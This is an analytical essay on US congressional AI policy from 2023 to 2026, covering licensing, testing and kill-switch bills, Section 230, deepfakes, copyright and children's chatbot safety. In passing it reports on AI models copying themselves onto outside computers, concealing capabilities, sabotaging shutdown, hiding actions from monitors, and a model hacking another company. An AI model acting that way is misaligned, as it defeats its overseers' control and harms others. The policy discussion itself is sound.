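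The period Amodei named ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. The forecast was therefore right about the direction and roughly right about the timing. But being unable to rule out significant help is a much weaker finding than establishing that a model "fills in all the missing pieces", and Anthropic was judging its own forecast. Whether anyone has carried out an attack is a poor test, since Amodei was predicting what models would be able to do, and he could be right about a "substantial risk" even if no attack occurred.

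The senators had little way to check any of this in 2023. Amodei gave no figures from the study in his opening statement, and said that Anthropic had briefed officials on the results. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is how to make a pathogen, but it made a public hearing a poor place to evaluate the evidence. Amodei said that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, and he asked Congress to fund NIST to improve it. He also asked for mandatory safety tests before release and tighter control of the chip supply chain.

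Bengio said that he and other leading researchers now expected human-level AI within "a few years or decades". The short end of that range, about five years, worried him because society would need longer to prepare. He also warned that anyone could cheaply retrain a published model, for example to act as an online troll, and he urged governments to stop companies from publishing more large models. Russell, who had spent a decade studying how to control machines more capable than people, wanted a mandatory off switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and compulsory recall of systems that violate the rules.

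*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses surprise at how much of the session dealt with threats to human existence. Hawley focused on corporate power. When he asked about press reports that Google had paid $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent in Anthropic, Amodei said they sounded broadly correct. Hawley also asked about supply chains and AI work that companies send overseas, according to his office's summary of the hearing (2023).

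### September 2023 and the rest of the year

The subcommittee's next AI hearing, on 12 September, centered on a legislative outline that Blumenthal and Hawley had published the week before, as the law firm Crowell explained in *Oversight of AI* (2023). The witnesses were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

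Smith called the outline "a strong and positive step" in written testimony that the company published as *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). According to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), he also wanted the government to license the operators of large data centers that run advanced models, and to make federal contractors vouch for their own AI practices when they bid. Dally dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction, seven weeks after Bengio and Russell had treated it as an urgent research problem before the same subcommittee. Hartzog thought popular remedies such as transparency and ethics principles were half measures that would leave the companies' power intact.

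A Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI transparency the same day, and the next day the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a series of private forums on AI (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Peters held the third hearing in his own series on 14 September. On 8 November his committee discussed the philosophy of AI, and experts again urged Congress not to repeat its past failures with new technology (Adkins, 2023, *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*). The House Oversight subcommittee discussed White House AI policy on 6 December.

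### Who testified, and who set the terms

The two March hearings and the three before Blumenthal's subcommittee had 16 witnesses between them.

| Hearing | Employed by a technology company | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March, Senate Homeland Security | None | Givens, Venkatasubramanian, Matheny |
| 8 March, House Oversight subcommittee | Crowder (IBM) | Schmidt, Mądry, Hickok |
| 16 May, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Altman (OpenAI), Montgomery (IBM) | Marcus |
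| 25 July, same subcommittee | Amodei (Anthropic) | Bengio, Russell |
| 12 September, same subcommittee | Smith (Microsoft), Dally (Nvidia) | Hartzog |

Six of the 16 witnesses came from companies, including five of the nine who appeared before Blumenthal, whose hearings drew the most attention. Some of the others also had industry ties, since Schmidt had run Google and Marcus had founded AI companies. No witness came from a labor union or a state government, and none testified as someone harmed by an AI system. Google and Meta sent no one. The selection is partly due to procedure, since the majority party chooses most of the witnesses. The committee's witness list for the House hearing marks only Hickok as the minority's choice. Coons also told the May hearing that his subcommittee would deal with AI and copyright separately.

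Some of the missing groups got into the record in writing. The May volume includes letters from Public Knowledge, a consumer group; Stability AI, a company known for openly released models; and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. It also includes a report from Hickok's center that takes up more than 1,200 pages.

Kennedy's joke was a bit unfair to the senators' understanding of AI. Hawley had the open letter wrong, but he brought a month-old paper showing that language models could predict the results of opinion surveys, and sensibly asked what a political campaign might do with such a model. Coons asked about training a model on written principles instead of examples of harmful text. Hirono found a real weakness in IBM's plan to regulate uses of AI, because the same chatbot can write a joke or election disinformation and it was unclear how the law would separate the two in advance. The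 questioning was weaker on facts that only the companies had. Marcus, sitting next to Altman, complained that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, but no senator asked Altman to disclose it.

That gap is one reason to suspect that the companies set the terms. Another is that Altman met privately with Blumenthal and Booker before he testified. He proposed licensing in May, and in July Blumenthal put it first in his list of standards with bipartisan support. Each company's preferred rules also suited its business. IBM, which mostly sells AI to other companies, wanted to regulate uses instead of the technology, and Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, proposed licenses for an industry that few newcomers could afford to enter anyway. Marcus warned the senators that a badly designed agency would burden small competitors and leave the big companies alone.

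The evidence on the other side is at least as good. Marcus, Bengio and Russell, none of whom spoke for a large AI company, supported licensing, and Graham and the Vermont Democrat Peter Welch each compared it to the rules for nuclear reactors. The companies disagreed, and in May IBM opposed the agency that OpenAI wanted. Altman said that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that startups and open-source developers should have lighter rules. Hawley ignored the companies' proposals and favored lawsuits.

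The companies strongly influenced which ideas got attention, but they did not control what senators made of them. It's harder to know how much the companies wanted the laws they asked for. Durbin said he could not remember large corporations coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Blumenthal had heard many industries endorse rules in general and then object to every actual rule, but he thought these witnesses were sincere. Neither chamber voted on a licensing bill, so Congress never tested their support.

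## The proposal to license powerful AI models

People who called for licenses in 2023 often meant different things by the word. Strictly, a license is permission that the law requires a company to get before it trains or releases a model. The licensing body can refuse permission or withdraw it later. Lindsey Graham cared most about the power to withdraw a license, because he thought companies would be more careful if an agency could put them out of business.

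Several milder rules also involve paperwork or tests, so they are easy to confuse with licensing.

| Rule | What the company must do | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| License | Get permission first, and keep meeting the conditions | Yes, and it can withdraw permission later |
| Registration | Give its name and details of its models | No, once the company has filed |
| Reporting | Send in information, such as test results or accidents | No |
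| Audit | Let outsiders check its work | Not through the audit alone |
| Compulsory testing | Hand over the model for tests | Only if the law sets a pass mark or lets an official refuse |
| Liability | Pay for harm if a court finds it responsible | Rarely, since most cases begin after the harm |

### Three plans from May 2023

Sam Altman gave his plan when John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It would set safety standards based on dangerous abilities, such as the ability to copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, and independent experts would also check the results. In his opening statement, Altman applied licensing to development as well as release, so a company might need permission before it started training. He warned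 that any threshold based on computation would have to change, probably downward, as developers learned to get the same abilities with less computation.

Gary Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. A developer would submit a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would decide whether it was good enough. Marcus was worried about scale, so his plan would in effect require a license for mass release but not for training. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he was willing to let research continue and saw room for releases to a million or even ten million people, but not to 100 million without outside review. Problems would then show up while a company could still fix them.

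IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to assess the effects of high-risk systems and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. A bank whose software discriminated against loan applicants would be as responsible as if an employee had discriminated against them. When Graham pressed her, Montgomery conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a license, but she preferred to start with existing regulators. Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked the money and legal powers, and she agreed.

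IBM's approach works well for the bank, which has a regulator and a reputation to protect, but badly for a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen. That use is already a crime, and someone planning it would ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment. Any regulation meant to prevent it therefore has to apply to the model.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In early September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that combined these ideas. The first part proposed a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, and the others covered legal responsibility for harm, national security, transparency, and protection of consumers and children. Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI and hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan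 framework for AI legislation*.

The outline covered advanced general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as its example, and any model used in "high-risk situations" such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). It was much broader than Altman's plan, which would have left out existing models such as GPT-4. The reference to facial recognition brought in IBM's idea of regulating by use, so a fairly weak model could need a license because of how a customer used it.

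It was also unclear how strict the license would be. According to the law firm Crowell, the oversight body could audit companies that applied for one. That power suggests it could also turn them down. But Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes the main duty as registering with the body. A statute would have had to settle whether registered companies still needed approval for each model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, likewise wrote that the key elements of developer licensing would first have to be defined.

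Hawley's support for the outline is a little surprising, given his distrust of agencies in May. The outline, which never became law, also included his preferred remedy, a right for injured people to sue.

### The case for licensing

The argument that Altman, Marcus and several senators were making has roughly this form:

1. Some AI models can cause severe harm.
2. Tests can reveal the danger before release.
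3. A government agency can judge the results competently and fairly.
4. Preventing the harm is worth the cost to competition and speed.
5. Therefore powerful models should need the agency's permission.

The case for licensing also depends on the claim that a milder rule would not be enough, which its supporters rarely spelled out. Their best argument for this claim is the size of the harm, since a court can make a company compensate a rejected job applicant, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

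**Severe harm.** In 2023 this premise was mostly a forecast. Opponents could say that a general licensing system was a heavy response to disasters nobody had seen, and some still say so. In September 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, called industry warnings about the end of humanity overstated. By then there was much better evidence of smaller but serious harms. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that a frontier model had hacked another AI company that July. A break-in is much less severe than a pandemic, but it shows that a model can do real damage that nobody ordered. Nuclear reactors are licensed to prevent disasters before one happens, so the lack of an AI disaster is a weak argument against the premise.

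The case for licensing as a way to detect dangers before release is weaker, and Marcus, who favored licensing, explained part of the reason. Testers learn little if the model has already seen similar questions in training, and outsiders did not know what the training data contained. Testers also don't examine everything that people build on top of a model. A few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, other developers built Auto-GPT, a program that let the model use the internet and write code with little supervision. A review of the model alone could easily have missed the risks of such a program. Models may also conceal what they can do, a possibility that Hawley and Blumenthal defined in their 2025 bill.

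Supporters can reply that drug trials miss side effects too, and that regulators deal with this by monitoring drugs after approval and recalling them if necessary. The comparison holds for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, but not for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters (also called weights) for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. A license that covers only release also would not cover a model that causes trouble while its developer is still using it internally.

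Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, doubted that a new agency would know enough. He told the witnesses that if it lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". He could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. Altman offered to suggest people to run the new system. His offer was helpful, but an agency that finds its staff through the companies it regulates is already some way toward regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Marcus feared that a captured agency would appear active but change little.

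Money can fix some of the shortage of expertise, and outside auditors can make capture harder. Companies that test their own models and decide what is safe have even more control than they would with a captured regulator. The lawsuits Hawley proposed are less vulnerable to capture, because a company cannot easily capture every judge and jury, but they usually come after the harm.

A newer objection is that a president could press the agency to approve a friendly company's model or withdraw a critic's license. Because of the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, Congress probably can no longer give an agency the independence that the 2023 framework called for. Clear criteria and appeals to the courts would limit such pressure, but a company can lose its market while it waits for a ruling.

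In 2023, Altman himself warned that licensing might slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, and that it might impose burdens OpenAI could handle but a startup could not. A high threshold for requiring a license would address much of the concern about startups, since very few companies can afford to train the largest models. It would help less with foreign competition, because developers abroad can publish model weights without a U.S. license.

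The delay a license would add depends on the timing of the government's review. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 between training it and releasing it. A review that ran alongside those tests might have added very little delay, but one that began after them, or had no deadline, could seriously harm a developer in a fast-moving industry.

The argument is strongest for a narrow license covering a few companies whose models stay on their own computers. It depends most on the premise that tests can detect dangerous models. If the tests are poor, a license can even do harm, because the public will take it as proof that the model is safe.

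### A small firm and a downloaded model

Suppose a large company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations (basic arithmetic calculations), gets a license and publishes the weights. A firm with ten employees downloads the model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on chemistry papers, using a ten-thousandth of the original computation. The firm wants to sell the result as a laboratory assistant, but the extra training also makes the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Does the firm need a license?

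Under Altman's simplest threshold, which is based on computation, whether the firm needs a license depends on whether the model's original training counts. If only the firm's own computation counts, the firm is far below any plausible limit, but so is anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards. If the original training counts too, every student who adjusts the model needs a license. A threshold based on abilities would cover a model made dangerous by removing its safeguards, but it would also require a tiny firm to prove what its model can do. Marcus's rule would probably exempt the firm until it had a huge number of customers. Under IBM's approach, the answer depends on how those customers use the assistant.

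The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), comes closer to an answer. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and treats anyone who "substantially modifies" one for commercial use as a developer, but it doesn't define "substantially". If the phrase covers the chemistry firm, the government could ask the firm for the model's training data, most of which it has never seen. The minimum fine for breaking the rules is $1 million a day, and small businesses are not exempt.

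The most workable approach is to put the main burden on the original company when it asks to publish the weights, because after that no one can block all the later versions at once. The agency would test the model with its safeguards removed and some specialist training added, as a hostile user might alter it. But safeguards on published models are often easy to remove, as Yoshua Bengio warned the Senate in July 2023. An agency that took the test seriously might therefore have to refuse nearly every open-weight model with dangerous knowledge, making the license close to a ban. That may be right for a model that can really help with a pathogen, but it would still hurt small firms and researchers a lot, and supporters of licensing should openly acknowledge this.

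### Altman changes his position

On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee at a hearing about competition with China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported that he now told them prior government approval of models would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, summarized the remark more broadly, as a rejection of any requirement that developers vet their models before release. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

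Altman had some basis for claiming consistency, though Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called his change of position an about-face. Altman had warned about China in 2023 and had meant the license for future systems. But AI had become more capable in the two years since, so by his own reasoning a license should have become more urgent. The setting had clearly changed. Republicans controlled the White House and the Senate, and Trump had made removing barriers to AI a priority. OpenAI also had far more to lose from a delay, with more than 500 million people using ChatGPT every week. These changes don't prove why Altman changed his mind.

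Altman clarified his position in June 2026, urging Congress to pay for more testing at the Commerce Department and more government experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons, but not to make companies get approval before releasing a model, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump had just signed EO 14409, which asks companies to submit models for voluntary testing and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

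Within weeks, OpenAI faced something very like a license. The administration asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" before the wide release, during talks with officials including the commerce and treasury secretaries, but he did not say what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

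The administration had made a request, and no licensing statute made it illegal to refuse, so this was not strictly a license. The difference may be small for a company that wants good relations with the government. An informal arrangement can also be worse than a license in one respect, because a licensing law would normally set out what a company must prove and how it can appeal, and OpenAI had no such law to rely on.

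OpenAI's position shifted again on 9 September 2026, when it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. It requested independent assessment, incident reports and compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Alignment here means that a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Such a gate is a safety standard if the company runs the evaluation and decides whether the model has passed, but it becomes a license, the prior approval that Altman had opposed in June, if a government official has to agree.

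### Testing and shutdown bills

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Releasing a model without doing so would be illegal. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes this as a ban on release until a model meets the bill's safety criteria, but the bill contains no such criteria. The department would test the model and give the company a report, and the company could release the model even if the report was very bad, as long as it had taken part in the program.

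The bill therefore requires testing but not a license, though officials might be able to delay a release by repeatedly asking for more information. It could lead to a license later. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Testing before licensing is sensible given the doubts about detection, because the government would learn how well the tests work before giving anyone the power to refuse a license. The fixed threshold is less sensible. The secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it, so the flexibility Altman had recommended in 2023 would depend on Congress acting quickly.

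Ted Lieu, whose ChatGPT resolution had opened the congressional debate, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a different approach in the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, a company could release a model without prior approval but would have to keep the technical means to shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order the company to restrict the model or shut it down after determining that a serious incident had occurred.

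In the sponsors' draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill's introduction, serious incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The draft covers models whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A company that disobeyed an order could have to pay up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though the request would not suspend the order, and could also go to a federal appeals court.

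Lieu and Moran's proposal resembles the power to withdraw a license, except that companies would not need a license to operate. That makes it cheaper for companies and less dependent on good tests, but the government could act only after something went wrong. The chemistry firm would be exempt because of its size. An order to the original developer would shut down that company's service but leave every downloaded copy running.

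Neither bill was close to passing in mid-September 2026. The Senate had referred Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to the Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Lieu was still asking colleagues to support the shutdown bill, which he had hoped to pass before the end of the year. Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

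## Liability, deepfakes, copyright and children

Only one of the harms to individuals that senators raised in 2023 has led to a federal law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the person's consent, including fakes made with AI. Musicians who object to AI training on their songs, and parents whose children came to harm after confiding in a chatbot, have had to rely mostly on lawsuits and the states. Senator Josh Hawley had wanted lawsuits all along. Whether such lawsuits succeed depends partly on how courts interpret Section 230.

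### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Under this immunity, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. For example, a dentist generally can't sue a review site over a customer's lie unless the site helped create it. The statute defines a provider of content as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. To decide whether a service meets that definition, courts usually ask whether it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

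Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a dentist, and it falsely replies that the dentist was convicted of fraud. The user only asked a question, and no website contains the sentence. The company behind the model is the only plausible author, so Section 230 probably doesn't protect the company.

Other cases are harder. A chatbot that copies a false sentence word for word from a web page acts much like a search engine, which generally has immunity for the extracts it shows. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* places AI search tools between a distributor and an author, because they select material from several sources and write new text. A user who asks for an article calling the dentist a fraud has supplied the lie. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the user and the model as co-creators, a status without clear precedent, according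 to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Another law professor, Jess Miers, told the magazine that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. That is fair, but a court can consider the user's conduct when deciding fault, without giving the company immunity.

The Congressional Research Service notes that, at a Supreme Court argument in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and so falls outside Section 230's protection. The law's two main authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Companies seem to expect to lose on this question. According to Fortune (2025), Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had not used Section 230 to defend itself against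 a family's lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, although no court had settled the issue.

In May 2025 the judge in a Florida case against Character.AI let most of the mother's claims go ahead, including those that treated the app as a defective product. Character.AI and Google later agreed to settle that case and others, as Legis1 reported, so no appeals court will review the ruling. A company without immunity can still win, as happened in Georgia, also in May 2025, when a judge rejected a radio host's defamation suit over a false ChatGPT answer that accused him of embezzlement. The judge did so partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

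### The bill to remove the doubt

Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* on 14 June 2023. According to a summary by Tech Policy Press, it would have removed Section 230 immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision" of generative AI. The bill created no new right to sue, so an injured person would still have needed a claim under another law.

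On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Two days earlier, a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and industry groups had written to Senate leaders opposing the bill, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

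The critics' best objection was to the word "involves". Chamber of Progress' *AI Bill Fails Unanimous Consent Vote in Senate* (2023) warned that the bill would create liability for autocorrect, grammar editors and photo touch-up tools. If a user wrote a libelous post and the site's grammar tool fixed a comma, the victim could argue that the claim involved generative AI. The drafters could have avoided this by removing immunity only where the AI supplied the unlawful part. But courts already apply something close to that test, so the narrower bill would mainly have spared plaintiffs a preliminary dispute over immunity.

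Hawley and Dick Durbin went further in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. In June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had instead introduced a bill to shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI, provided they published certain information about their models. Neither bill became law.

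At a later AI hearing, Hawley himself described the weakness of relying on lawsuits. He imagined someone using AI to manipulate a person's image and said of going to court, "Most people don't have money for that" (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans’ Work Products & Images*). Contracts can also keep a case out of court. In November 2026, he and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from relying on advance agreements to arbitrate when a minor is harmed online. Another of their bills would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that it was part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill.

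### Deepfakes

Blumenthal's cloned voice raised the question of how people could tell that a recording was fake. In EO 14110, Biden gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate content and to label and detect AI output. The report also had to cover ways to stop models from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people. The order did not require companies to label AI output.

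NIST published the final report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, in November 2024. It covers two main ways of recording provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how people have changed it:

- **Signed metadata.** A camera or an AI tool attaches a record to the file and seals it with a cryptographic signature. Anyone who alters the file breaks the seal, but anyone who takes a screenshot gets a clean copy with no record at all.
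- **Watermarks.** The tool hides a pattern in the content itself, for instance by slightly changing pixels or by favoring certain words. Software that knows the pattern can find it later. A watermark survives a screenshot more often, but heavy editing or paraphrasing can destroy it, and someone running a downloaded model can often switch it off.

NIST concluded that no single technique would be enough. Many tools add no mark, so an unmarked picture isn't necessarily real. Labels could have helped with a fake recording of a senator, if platforms displayed them. They do much less for a teenager whose classmates pass around a fake nude, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

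The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or a "digital forgery", and to threaten to publish them. For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum prison term for publishing is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The act does not criminalize making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

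Platforms that mainly host users' content had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. They must delete the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Justice Department prosecutes individuals, and the FTC enforces the removal duty. Newsroom America reported that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, as the duty took effect. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to complain about a missed deadline.

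Free speech groups objected that the act neither penalizes false requests nor provides a way to restore lawful content. With 48 hours to decide, a platform may find it safest to delete whatever anyone complains about, including journalism. Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025 when he told Congress he would use the law for himself too. The risk is real, but the act defines intimate images narrowly enough that a moderator can usually recognize one by looking, which would not be true under a rule against "misleading" content.

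Minnesota tried to ban "nudification" tools themselves, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick (2026) thinks such apps are indefensible but judged the law so broad that it was pretty clearly unconstitutional.

### Copyright

When Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to promise not to train on musicians' work without consent, it was unclear whether the law required consent. Copying a protected work normally requires permission unless it is "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it produces something new; the nature of the original; how much the copier took; and the effect on the original's market.

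The first major rulings came in 2025. In February a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool that was not generative AI. In June two judges in San Francisco ruled in cases about chatbots trained on books, and reached similar results for different reasons.

Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic had made fair use of books by training Claude on them, because training served a very different purpose from the books themselves. He did not excuse the more than seven million pirated copies that the company had downloaded for a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had produced too little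 evidence. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write.

Alsup's comparison is weak because no school can produce millions of books in an afternoon. In its May 2025 advance report on AI training, the Copyright Office was closer to Chhabria. It found that some training is fair use, but that a company exceeds fair use when it uses vast numbers of works commercially to make content that competes with them, especially if it obtained the works illegally. Courts can ignore the report. The White House dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report's release, and she sued.

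None of this gives musicians control over imitations of their style, which copyright doesn't protect. The song in the style of Garth Brooks that Blackburn had requested would infringe only if it copied existing lyrics or music. In July 2024 the Copyright Office recommended a separate federal law against unauthorized digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. The NO FAKES Act would create one, and the White House offered to support it in June 2026 as part of a trade over state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The music industry has meanwhile used lawsuits to get licenses. Universal settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio's rival Suno a month later.

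### Children and chatbots

In 2023 senators talked about children mainly as victims of social media. At a hearing Hawley chaired on 16 September 2025, parents testified about AI chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son had died after discussing suicide at length with ChatGPT, and the family was suing OpenAI. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the following month. Legislators later introduced or amended several other bills to address chatbots.

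| Bill | What it would do | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors; punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, 30 April |
| CHATBOT Act | Require parental consent for minors' accounts; refer suicidal children to crisis services | Senate Commerce Committee approved it, 5 August |
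| Youth AI Privacy Act | Ban advertising to minors through chatbots; limit how long companies keep memories of their conversations | Same committee, same day |
| Children's AI Toy Safety Act | Order a study of AI toys and a plan from two agencies | Same committee, same day |
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | Make platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors | Same committee, same day; Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the autumn |
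| KIDS Act | Require "reasonable policies" against certain harms, and parental controls for chatbots | House passed it 267–117, 29 June |

None had become law by early December, and unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The disputes are mostly about age checks and legal duties. A company can't treat minors differently without knowing which users are minors. An Electronic Frontier Foundation analyst, quoted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), expected the KIDS Act to push services toward demanding identity documents or face scans, even though the bill doesn't explicitly require them. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported complaints that the GUARD Act's wording was too broad. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) described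 disagreement even over the privacy bill. Cruz wanted to let parents allow longer memory, which helps with learning a language, while Maria Cantwell thought unlimited memory was too risky for children.

States have moved faster. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argued for parental controls and targeted safeguards over bans. Ambrose's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, receives money from technology companies. These companies also lobby in the states. Google has helped write chatbot bills there while seeking exemptions for some of its products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

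### Why one proposal became law

The usual explanation for the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act is that legislators could meet victims of deepfakes. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her and her friends. Snapchat took months to remove them, and did so only after Cruz's office intervened. Nobody could bring a comparable witness to a hearing on licensing, because the worst harms it was meant to prevent were still forecasts. The act also required little of companies, several of which supported it. The Senate passed it without objection, and the House passed it by 409 to 2.

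The same explanation fits KOSA less well, because bereaved parents have lobbied for it for years and the Senate passed an earlier version 91–3, according to Legis1. But KOSA would make platforms judge in advance what might harm a child. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) identifies that duty as the largest gap between the two chambers. A bill may therefore need both identifiable victims and a simple remedy.

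The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of AI-made intimate images sue the people responsible. It concerns many of the same victims as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and puts no new duty on platforms, but it still has not passed the House. The Senate passed it without objection in July 2024, and the House let it die. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, and Mollenkamp reported that the House had not taken it up by 17 November. House leaders may think the TAKE IT DOWN Act has dealt with the problem, but that can't explain why the House didn't pass the bill in 2024, before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law.

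The TAKE IT DOWN Act's history suggests that White House support had been missing. The Senate first passed the bill in December 2024, but that version also died in the House. Much the same bill became law five months later, after Melania Trump had campaigned for it and President Trump had told Congress that he looked forward to signing it.

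## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

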